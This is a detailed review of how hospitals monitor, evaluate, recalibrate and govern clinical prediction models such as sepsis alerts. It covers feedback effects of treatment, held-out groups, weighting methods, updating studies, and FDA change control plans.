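The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospital alerts meet these conditions. At Michigan, clinicians were already testing or treating most septic patients early, so the earlier policy was somewhere between treating everyone and treating nobody. A change in patient mix can also lower a prognostic model's AUC without any change in treatment. A hospital that sees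 its AUC fall therefore cannot use the table to conclude that the tool is working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for retrospectively evaluating tools that hospitals deployed without a proper evaluation.

The calibration result carries over better, at least for totals. When a model is well calibrated, the expected number of events equals the sum of the predicted risks. So if the model is still well calibrated and patients' scores have the same distribution as before, the expected number of events has not changed, however many inputs the model uses. Some patients may have benefited and others may have been harmed, but these effects must cancel out in the total.

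van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a beneficial feedback effect might also explain results such as the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, but that study left out stays with live alerts.

### Feedback effects observed in real hospitals

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, proofs and invented examples. Observations from real hospitals are much rarer, partly because the observer has to know what would have happened without the prediction.

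The clearest real case is the care of patients in a coma. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses doctors who predict a poor outcome, withdraw life-sustaining treatment for that reason, and so bring about the patient's death. If doctors do this for 100 patients, all 100 predictions will appear correct even if 20 of the patients would have avoided a poor outcome with continued treatment, so no one can count the errors.

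If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, they learn nothing when the prediction proves correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. The record looks the same in both cases, whether the patient would have died anyway or might have recovered with treatment. A model trained on such records would learn the doctors' past decisions along with the course of the illness.

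This makes accuracy in use a poor target for developers. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on performativity and describe a measure called performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], averaged over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is its error on a case, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases once people act on its predictions. A mortality model could have a low performative risk because doctors withdrew treatment from patients it predicted would die. A readmission model that prompted effective follow-up care would have a high risk by this measure.

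Similar harm could occur in intensive care, though the published examples are hypothetical. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that uses a model to decide who can have ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital excludes anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't receive ECMO and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody finds out whether it could now save such patients.

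The hospital tools described so far show only hints of feedback. For example, the veterans' risk score may have overpredicted partly because staff prevented some of the events it predicted. In Toronto, death or intensive care followed a larger share of CHARTwatch alerts in live use than in the silent run, perhaps because the alerts prompted some of the transfers to intensive care, which then counted as correct predictions. Neither hospital system had a random comparison group, which could have shown whether feedback caused these results.

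Hospital records offer better evidence of the reverse effect, in which clinicians influence the score, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that accuracy gained from clinicians' judgments may not carry over to other hospitals. Once alerts are live, scores and clinicians influence each other, and an analyst needs the exact times of scores and treatment orders to separate the two effects.

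A hospital without a comparison group can at least estimate how large a feedback effect could be. Balcarcel and colleagues advise hospitals to measure how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. At UC San Diego, nurses contacted a physician for 55% of alerts. If staff in the opening example acted on alerts at that rate and treatment halved the risk, the share of correct alerts would fall from 40% to about 29%. Feedback alone probably wouldn't explain a fall to 20%.

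### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct remedy is to choose a held-out group of patients at random and withhold the model's output from the staff who care for them. These patients can still have any test or treatment their doctors think they need, so their outcomes show the risk under usual care without the tool, which is the risk the model should predict.

If the hospital in the opening example withheld 100 of the 1,000 alerts, it would expect about 40 of those 100 patients to have the event. Alerts would have prevented about 20 of those events. The standard error of the estimated risk would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points on either side of the estimate. To halve the error, the hospital would have to withhold 400 alerts, which would lead to about 80 avoidable events.

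Withholding alerts for some patients lets the hospital tell a successful tool from an inaccurate one. If 40% of the held-out patients have the event and 20% of the others do, the predictions are right and the alerts work. If the rate is 20% in both groups, the model overestimates risk and the alerts have no effect. With 900 patients in the alerted group, a gap of 20 points would be about four times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

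Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, propose using the held-out patients to retrain the model as well. The hospital trains the new version only on these patients' records, so that it doesn't learn from outcomes the old version changed. The held-out sample must come from the whole population, including patients with low scores, because a model trained only on flagged patients could not learn which patients need no intervention.

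Choosing which patients go without the score involves a conflict between statistics and ethics. A simple random sample taken without asking for consent represents the population best. Volunteers have agreed to go without the score, but they differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate for the kinds of people who seldom volunteer. The hospital could instead choose whole clinics or districts at random. Everyone in one place would then receive the same care, but care would differ between places, and a few unusual clinics could distort the sample.

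Withholding a useful warning may also breach a doctor's duty to act in the patient's interest. Chislett and colleagues answer that without a held-out group, the model may become less accurate for everyone, including people whose risk it underestimates. Whether this justifies withholding scores depends on the tool. They think a case can be made for it with SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admission within a year for people in Scotland. General practitioners see the scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so withholding one is unlikely to cause immediate harm. Epic's sepsis model warns of an imminent danger to people already in hospital, and they call a held-out group for it a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

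That judgment assumes that the sepsis alerts help. At Michigan, about one in 38 patients flagged by the first version had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Withholding 100 alerts would have denied roughly three such patients a possibly useful warning. This is a serious risk, since sepsis can kill within days, but the hospital did not know whether the warnings led to faster treatment. MetroHealth tested warnings from the same model in a randomised trial.

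Doctors usually accept randomisation when they don't know which option is better. Chislett and colleagues note that this uncertainty could exist for a prediction tool only when a hospital first introduces it, before anyone has established whether it works. The launch is therefore the best time for a held-out group. A silent run just before launch also shows outcomes without the alerts and deprives nobody of an established benefit, but its results become outdated as patients and treatments change.

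### Using patients whom staff did or did not treat

Even if a hospital shows every alert, staff may leave some flagged patients untreated. The raw event rate among these untreated patients is misleading because staff tend to treat the sickest patients. Weighting the untreated patients based on their chance of treatment can correct for this.

| | Sicker patients | Less sick patients |
|---|---|---|
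| Number flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Risk without treatment | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of treatment | 90% | 50% |
| Untreated patients | 50 | 250 |
| Events among them | 30 | 50 |

Of the 300 untreated patients, 80 have events, a rate of 27%, but the true risk without treatment is 40%. To recover the true risk, the analyst weights each untreated patient by one divided by that patient's chance of going untreated. Each sicker patient had a one in ten chance and so counts as ten people, while each less sick patient had a one in two chance and counts as two. With these weights, the 30 events among sicker patients and 50 among less sick patients become 30 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 400 events among 1,000 patients, which is 40%.

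Weighting works only if staff leave some patients of every kind untreated. If they treated all the sicker patients, there would be no untreated outcomes from that group to weight. Feng and colleagues point out that this is more likely when the model is more accurate, presumably because staff trust it more. The record must also contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, but a doctor who treats a patient for looking unwell may not record that reason. Chislett and colleagues add that most British health care settings don't record which treatments followed from a score.

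Some hospitals also assign support by fixed rules. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, give the example of support for patients who score above 10 on LACE, an index of readmission risk. If every patient above 10 gets the support, the analyst has no untreated patients in that group to weight.

Chen and colleagues used data from a trial at the University of Michigan's medical centre that avoided this problem by randomising the treatment rather than the alert. The centre was already phoning patients after discharge to check on them. In the trial, it chose at random which of 1,518 patients to call, and tracked whether each had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The review board classed the trial as quality improvement of an existing service and waived consent. The centre wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model was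 better than LACE at predicting which patients would be readmitted if they weren't called.

The control group can give an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but the usual analysis discards the treatment group, which included 58% of the patients. Averaging the AUCs from the two groups would be a mistake. If a model gave high scores to the patients whom the calls helped most, many of its correct predictions would look like errors, and the average would be lower because the model had identified the patients the hospital most wanted to find.

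The new method estimates how the treated patients would have fared without a call, in two ways. The analyst first uses the control group to estimate ω(*x*), the risk of readmission without a call for a patient with characteristics *x*. A treated patient with an ω of 0.3 then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who stayed out of hospital. This ignores what actually happened to the patient, so the analyst also estimates τ(*x*), the change in risk caused by the call, and uses it to correct the real outcome *y*, which is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise:

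weight as a readmitted patient = *y* − τ(*x*).

If the call lowered a patient's risk by 10 percentage points, τ is −0.1. A patient who stayed out of hospital counts as 0.1 of a readmission, to allow for the chance that the call prevented one. The analyst calculates an AUC with each set of weights, averages the two, and combines the result with the control group's AUC in proportion to group size.

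To have an 80% chance of showing that Epic's model was better than LACE, the usual analysis needed data from more than 1,000 patients, the simple average close to 500, and the new method about 200. Needing fewer patients doesn't prove that the new method's estimates were more accurate, because the simple average also needed fewer than the usual analysis, even though it is biased.

Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the researchers knew the right answer. These tests used artificial data and the records of 15,806 patients with urinary infections, whose lab results showed how the bacteria would respond to either of two drugs. In the infection data, the new method ranked models more accurately than the usual analysis in samples of up to 1,000 patients. In the artificial data, its advantage shrank as the estimates of ω and τ got worse. A sample of 200 patients from the Michigan trial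 would include only about 84 controls, which is very little data for estimating either quantity.

### Control charts that allow for treatment

A hospital that wants continuous monitoring has to build such corrections into its control charts. Feng and colleagues compared several ways to do this for a simulated readmission model. The model estimates each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment after five days, and the doctor decides whether to schedule one. The researchers considered three criteria for raising an alarm.

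| Criterion | What raises an alarm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The positive or negative predictive value for all patients falls below a minimum | Can miss a decline in one group |
| Accuracy by group | Either value falls below a minimum in a group chosen in advance | Needs more data at the start, and may not cover the right group |
| Overconfidence | Predicted risks are more extreme than true risks for any kind of patient | Hard to interpret, and sensitive to errors the model had from the start |

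The overconfidence criterion requires that

*s* × (predicted risk − true risk) ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerated error and *s* is 1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for the rest. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, predicting 80% when the true risk is 70% breaks the rule, and so does predicting 10% when the true risk is 20%. Predicting 80% when the true risk is 90% does not, because that prediction is too cautious.

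In the simulation, the true risks changed suddenly by 10 or 20 points after the 500th patient. The change affected either everyone or only a subgroup, and either patients with a follow-up appointment or those without. The researchers ran cumulative-sum charts for each criterion, once with data from doctors who closely followed the model and once with data from patients whose treatment was partly random. They also ran a chart of average accuracy that did not account for treatment.

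The unadjusted chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but this was because doctors' use of the model had already lowered the positive predictive value before anything went wrong, so the chart started closer to its alarm threshold. The same bias could cause a false alarm about a model that had not changed. In other settings, the unadjusted chart was among the slowest. When doctors give appointments to high-risk patients, the patients without appointments are mostly at low risk, which makes the negative predictive value look better than it should and can hide a decline.

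Among the adjusted charts, the overconfidence chart consistently detected the change most reliably, with the largest advantage when the change was small or affected few patients. It compares each outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received, so it needs no weights and a few patients with very large weights cannot dominate the total. Assigning treatment partly at random made little difference to this chart. For the other criteria, randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because it left fewer patients in the group without an appointment.

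Feng and colleagues consider using the overconfidence chart with non-randomised data a reasonable choice for this model. Many hospitals could not use the chart as it stands, because it needs a separate risk estimate for each treatment option and tools such as Epic's sepsis model give only one score. With non-randomised data, the chart also assumes that the record contains every important reason for a doctor's choice of treatment. The researchers did not test the chart on a live tool.

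### Trials of patient outcomes

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not show whether the tool improves patients' outcomes. To measure that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to see the predictions or not and compares the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because more patients would have died under the caregivers who used the model. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is easier, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result.

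Researchers in Wales ran a randomised stepped-wedge trial of a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions, according to Chislett and colleagues. In this design, every primary care practice eventually gets the tool, but chance determines the order. This can make a trial easier to accept, because no one is permanently denied the tool. The researchers measured patients' outcomes and their use of health services.

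Trials are slow and need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 patients in each arm. It needs more if it randomises wards or hospitals instead of individual patients, because patients in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, and that by then the model may be outdated because patients or care have changed. A result from one hospital also may not apply to another with different staff and treatments.

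A trial can also help a hospital maintain the tool afterwards. Its control arm serves as a held-out group if the software calculates and stores those patients' scores without showing them to clinicians. If the trial shows that the tool saves lives, withholding it becomes much harder to justify ethically, so the hospital may not get another chance to collect such records.

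## Recalibrating and retraining a model in use

If a model predicts more events than occur even among held-out patients, whose staff saw no alerts, its predictions are too high and need correcting. The hospital's options range from moving the alert threshold to building a replacement model. Larger changes fix more kinds of fault, but they need more data and can introduce new errors.

If an input is broken, the hospital should repair it first, as the CHARTwatch developers did when they rescaled the results of a new troponin test. Adjusting the model's output instead would have changed the predictions for patients who never had the test.

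### Five sizes of change

| Change | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Move the alert threshold | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking |
| Adjust the intercept | Predictions that are too high or too low overall | Predictions that are too extreme, errors in one group, poor ranking |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | The same, plus predictions that are too extreme or too cautious | Errors in one group, poor ranking |
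| Refit the coefficients | Inputs that have become more or less important | Effects of anything the inputs do not measure |
| Rebuild with new inputs | New treatments, tests or codes | Faulty outcome labels, including those that treatment has altered |

Adjusting the intercept or slope is called recalibration, and both use the same formula:

logit(new *p*) = *a* + *b* × logit(old *p*),

where logit(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*. Analysts already fit this line to measure calibration. To recalibrate, they use it to replace each old probability with a new one. Fixing *b* at 1 and estimating only *a* adjusts the intercept. The analyst needs only past predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can recalibrate a commercial model without knowing its formula.

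Suppose the predictions average 10%, but only 6% of patients have the event. The log-odds are −2.20 for 10% and −2.75 for 6%, so *a* is about −0.55. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, which the correction lowers to −1.40, a risk of about 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, this patient no longer triggers an alert.

This calculation is slightly off when risks vary between patients. If the model had given 80% of patients a risk of 5% and the rest 30%, the correct shift would be −0.61, and a 30% risk would become 19%. Statistical software finds the exact shift by fitting the line to individual patients.

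Adjusting the intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. The hospital could produce the same alerts by leaving the probabilities alone and raising the threshold from 25% to about 37%. Adjusting the intercept is better if staff read the probabilities, because otherwise a displayed risk of 30% would still mean an actual risk of 20%. For a score that isn't a probability, such as Epic's, moving the threshold is simpler.

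The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. The ranking still doesn't change as long as *b* is positive.

Recalibration cannot repair a change that affects only some patients. Suppose the model gives everyone a risk of 10%, and a new drug has cut the true risk to 2% for the half who take it. The overall event rate is now 6%, so adjusting the intercept gives everyone a risk of 6%, which is too high for patients on the drug and too low for the others, whose true risk is still 10%. The total number of predicted events would be right, so a hospital that checked only the total would think the repair had worked. The developers would have to rebuild the model with the drug as an input.

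### Lung transplants: recalibrating against refitting

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used stored records of US lung transplants to test repeated updating of a model that predicted death within a year of the operation. They built the model on patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Every quarter they updated the model and tested the new version on the next quarter's patients.

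The researchers compared five strategies. One used a series of statistical tests each quarter to decide whether to leave the model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. They also varied how much recent data went into each update. One quarter contained about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and eight quarters contained about 480 deaths. The table gives the calibration slope, which should be 1, and the Brier score, which should be low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival).

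| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, one quarter of data | Brier score, eight quarters | Slope, one quarter | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Adjust intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Let tests choose | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
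| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter of data gave a Brier score no better than never updating, and a far worse calibration slope. Each refit had to estimate 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that the model used as an input, so its effect could not be estimated from those quarters. With eight quarters of data, refitting performed only as well as recalibration. The testing procedure needed only half as many updates, but with one quarter of data it chose a full refit five times.

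Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updating worked better under every strategy, but their results support this for recalibration, where the differences were small, and not for refitting. When they used only data collected since the last update, refitting every two years gave an AUC of 0.601, compared with 0.570 for refitting every quarter. Quarterly refits on two years of records did as well as refits every two years, so the amount of data seems to explain the gap.

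The benefit of recalibration was also modest. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115. The original model scored worse, and the recalibrated versions scored only slightly better. Recalibration removed the overprediction, but the model still ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of about 0.60.

The results also depend on updating the model sooner than a real hospital could. The study used each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, when a hospital would still be waiting for most of them.

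### Covid-19: updating when the error passes a limit

Levy, Coppa and colleagues allowed for this delay in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022). Their model estimated the probability that patients admitted with Covid-19 to Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, would survive for 28 days. They built it with data from patients in the first weeks of the pandemic, when 77% survived, and tested it on 25,677 later patients, of whom 89% survived. Without updates, the model still had an AUC of 0.76, but its probabilities were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points. At many thresholds its net benefit was negative, so staff would have done better to ignore it.

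The updating program measured calibration in a window of 2,000 patients and moved the window forward 500 patients at a time. At the average rate of admissions, the program checked calibration about every two weeks. It updated the model whenever the average error exceeded 3 percentage points.

| Update method | Average error in the probabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points |
| Adjust intercept | 2.1 points |
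| Adjust intercept and slope | 1.6 points |
| Refit with the same inputs | 1.4 points |
| Choose inputs again and refit | 1.9 points |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adjusting the intercept, as expected when survival has risen for most patients. The results were similar for an ordinary logistic regression and boosted decision trees. After recalibration, the AUC over the whole period fell from 0.758 to 0.755. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of patients within one version of the model, but this AUC also compares patients from different months, whose scores had received different corrections.

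Triage teams at Northwell used the survival score to help decide on levels of care and discharge, but the researchers ran the automatic updates only on stored records. The study therefore doesn't show how clinicians would react to a score whose meaning was corrected every few weeks.

### When updating makes a model worse

Death rates fell in both studies, so there was a large error to correct. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, also simulated a setting where nothing changed, with a constant event rate of 5% a year. There, the updated models were slightly worse calibrated than the original. The original used a year of data from 10,000 simulated patients, while each update used only three months of data, so its estimates were noisier.

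When the event rate gradually fell to 2% or rose to 8%, all the updating methods improved calibration, and quarterly updates generally did better than a single update. The choice of method mattered more when the researchers introduced a new treatment. With new patients arriving each quarter, the original model eventually predicted about three times too many events. Quarterly recalibration reduced the excess to roughly a third, and refitting almost eliminated it.

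When the treatment also went to a small group of patients with another illness, refitting was often impossible because few of these patients had an event. The researchers could refit the model in only 5%, 25% and 32% of the simulated datasets in three successive quarters, and they kept the previous version in the others. In this case, recalibration gave better-calibrated predictions on average than refitting.

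A Bayesian method coped well with both situations. It starts from the old coefficients and moves them only as far as the new data justify:

new coefficients ~ Normal(old coefficients, old uncertainty / ξ).

The analyst starts from this distribution and then adds the new data. The old uncertainty is the variance of the previous estimates, and ξ is a number no greater than 1 that gradually reduces the weight of old data. The researchers used 0.9, which increases the variance by about 11% at each update. On a million real patient records, one update took 12 to 24 hours.

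Tanner and colleagues used those records, which came from British general practices, to predict deaths from Covid-19 within 70 days. Their results show that recalibrating to the recent past works only if the near future resembles it. A model recalibrated on August to October 2020, when deaths were low, underpredicted deaths in the following winter wave by a factor of more than 20. The original model, from the first wave, underpredicted them by a factor of less than two. Refitting and the Bayesian method gave nearly correct totals, probably because those models also used the local infection rate as an input.

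### How much data to wait for

When events are uncommon, the standard error of a recalibrated intercept is roughly 1/√(number of events), or about 0.1 with 100 events. The shift of −0.55 in the worked example would then have a margin of error of about ±0.2, and the patient's new risk could be anywhere from 17% to 23%.

This also gives a rough test of whether an update is worthwhile. If the model's true error, measured in log-odds, is smaller than the standard error, the correction will on average add more error than it removes. With 100 events, the event rate must be wrong by about 10% before recalibration helps, and with 25 events, by about 20%. The hospital has only an estimate of the true error, so it should wait until that estimate is at least twice the standard error.

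| Change | Rough amount of data | When to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A few days of scores to control the number of alerts; labelled cases to check sensitivity | When alerts overwhelm staff, or after any other change to the model |
| Adjust the intercept | 100 events | When a scheduled check finds a clear overall error |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | 200 events | When predictions are also too extreme or too cautious |
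| Refit | 30 events per coefficient | When errors remain in particular groups after recalibration |
| Rebuild | As much as for the original model | When a new treatment, test or coding system makes the old inputs inadequate |

These amounts are guides rather than established minimums. The figure of 200 matches the number of events statisticians suggest for a calibration plot. The figure for refitting comes only from the lung-transplant study, where about four deaths per coefficient were far too few and about 32 were enough for refitting to match recalibration.

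Hospitals also have to choose between updating a model on a schedule and updating it after an alarm. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, contrast two examples. QRISK's developers update this British model of cardiovascular risk every year. EuroSCORE's developers replaced their model after about 13 years, by which time it was greatly overpredicting deaths. Annual recalibration takes little work and would have prevented much of that error, so a fixed schedule suits large, slowly changing populations.

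The Northwell design is better for a single hospital. The hospital checks the model on a schedule but updates it only if the error exceeds a limit set in advance, which avoids needless changes when the model is still accurate. The limit must be higher than the error that chance alone would produce, or a small hospital will keep updating its model in response to noise.

After a sudden change, the hospital also has to choose which patients to use for recalibration. Suppose the event rate falls from 10% to 6% overnight and the hospital recalibrates on its last 2,000 patients, only 500 of whom came after the change. The average rate among those 2,000 is 9%, so the correction will be much too small. If the hospital knows the date of the change, it can discard the earlier patients and wait for enough new ones. Meanwhile, it can move the alert threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable. When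 change is gradual, using patients from a longer period gives steadier estimates, but they always lag behind current conditions. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a model built on five years of steadily changing data is calibrated to the middle of that period.

### Testing each new version

Even adjusting the intercept changes who triggers an alert. Refitting can also change how patients are ranked and make the old alert threshold unsuitable. A hospital should therefore test a refitted or rebuilt model as it would a new one, on patients admitted after those in the training data, and preferably in a silent run alongside the old version.

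Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, show why one measure of accuracy is not enough. They retrained a sepsis model ten times and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. They then used preset rules to decide whether to approve each version, approve it with conditions, send it to clinicians for review or reject it. They also damaged some of the training data to see whether the rules would respond correctly.

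| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 93% | 0.922 | Approve |
| Seventh retraining | 70% | 95% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| Ninth retraining | 82% | 86% | 0.919 | Approve |
| Tenth retraining, on corrupted data | 43% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject |

The last version missed more than half of the septic patients, yet its AUC had barely fallen. Someone who checked only the AUC might have released it. The seventh retraining went to clinical review because its sensitivity was more than 1.5 percentage points below the original's, although still above the absolute minimum. As in routine monitoring, comparing each version with the same original keeps small losses from adding up.

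The rules were less strict about false alarms. The ninth retraining passed even though the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert had risen from 7% to 14%. The minimum specificity was only 60%. The thresholds were illustrative, and the researchers designed the scenarios to produce particular decisions, so the study tests the logic of the rules rather than their value in a hospital. A hospital that copied the method would need a limit on extra false alerts as well as on missed cases.

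If a model updates continuously, nobody has time to test each version before the next replaces it. Jenkins and colleagues propose validating the whole updating system instead. The current version scores each patient before the outcome is known, and the hospital later compares the score with the outcome. These comparisons measure how well the updating procedure works over many versions, although any single version could still be faulty.

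### Updates that regulators approve in advance

Regulation can discourage manufacturers from updating a model if each significant change needs a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, according to Healthcare Dive. Its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer obtain approval for specified future changes when it applies to sell the device. AI devices on the market at the time of the paper were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change in use.

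FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their effects. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, adds that the methods should include acceptance criteria set in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application.

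A plan for a sepsis model could, for instance, let the manufacturer re-estimate *a* and *b* every quarter from at least 200 events. It could allow the new version to replace the old one only if the new version met minimum sensitivity and specificity on later patients. Writing such a plan for a rebuild is harder, because nobody can specify in advance how to use a test or treatment that doesn't exist yet.

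One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients who weren't used for training, and checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the original in any patient group they compared. Fibresolve helps with diagnosis rather than producing a running risk score, but the same tests would suit a hospital prediction model.

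Few AI devices have such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to using them remain unidentified.

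The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on 30 April 2026, but FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists no authorised plan for changing the model after clearance. The manufacturer does have a plan to monitor the device's accuracy and investigate any decline, as FDA (2024) requires for this type of software. If monitoring shows that the model needs recalibrating, the manufacturer must decide whether the change requires a new application.

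The device's clearance also shows that a regulator can accept a device that misses a preset criterion. The study's target was for the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 80%, but sensitivity was 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. According to FDA (2026), the device still qualified on the totality of its performance. There would be less room for such discretion with an update under a change control plan if the plan made meeting the target a condition of release.

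The rules for these plans are now fairly settled in the United States. The FDA published guidance in December 2024 and a final version on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). Its broader guidance on managing AI devices after release has been a draft since January 2025, and finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

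Other regulators are taking similar steps. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In the European Union, the AI Act already allows some changes that a manufacturer has documented in advance, and a proposed reform would add change control plans to medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* cautions that these plans would cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. The plans could therefore make routine recalibration easier, but a manufacturer might still need a new assessment before releasing a fix for an unforeseen failure.

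## Deciding when to pause or retire a model

While a hospital waits for a model to be repaired, it has to decide whether staff should keep seeing the scores. Monitoring alone doesn't settle this. Michigan, for example, kept using Epic's first sepsis model for more than three years after its own researchers had shown that it performed poorly.

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on clinical AI for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all knew that a model's performance can decline, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models. One informatics specialist's team had drift thresholds and usually tried retraining when a model crossed them, but was otherwise "trying to decide what we're gonna do". A computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong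 results for six months until a researcher happened to notice. Most interviewees worked in the United States and all did some academic research, so hospitals without research staff may well do less.

Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is strategic, because institutions are not always liable for harms they never knew about. A more ordinary problem is that, after an alarm, someone can nearly always give a good reason to wait for another month of data. A hospital can limit such delays by choosing its response before the alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends giving every monitored condition a threshold, a required response with a deadline, and a person or body with authority to resolve it. This approach also suits hospital software. For example, if more than 15% of inpatients trigger a sepsis alert on three consecutive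 days, a rule might require the clinical lead to pause the alerts within a day or record a reason for keeping them.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

Stanford Health Care has built its monitoring around such commitments. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three parts. System integrity means the software runs without errors and changes to other hospital systems haven't disrupted it. Performance means its output stays accurate as medical practice and the input data change. Impact means it still benefits patients and clinicians. For each part, a plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and how.

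One of Stanford's conventional models screens for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, in which arteries in the legs or other extremities become clogged. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes the workflow, which went live in May 2025 with a monitoring plan under the same three headings. The model uses primary care patients' diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and prescriptions to identify those likely to have the disease. Flagged patients answer questions about symptoms online or when they arrive for an appointment. If they have symptoms, their primary care doctor receives a notification and can refer them to a vascular clinic for a test of blood flow in the limbs.

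A plan for this tool could look like the one below. The responsible roles come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the Stanford paper. The metrics, dates and actions are illustrative.

| Part | Metric | Review | Responsible | Action if the metric fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of eligible patients who received a score on time | Daily | Data engineers | Stop sending questionnaires until the data feed works |
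| Performance | Share of tested patients who have the disease | Quarterly | Data scientists and informatics staff | Find the cause, then recalibrate, retrain or retire |
| Impact | Share of flagged patients who reach the blood-flow test | Quarterly | Analysts and the department that owns the workflow | Change the workflow, and retire the tool if that fails |

Only patients whom the model flagged and who reported symptoms are tested, so the performance metric doesn't measure how many cases the model missed. To estimate that, Stanford would need to test some unflagged patients or follow their later diagnoses.

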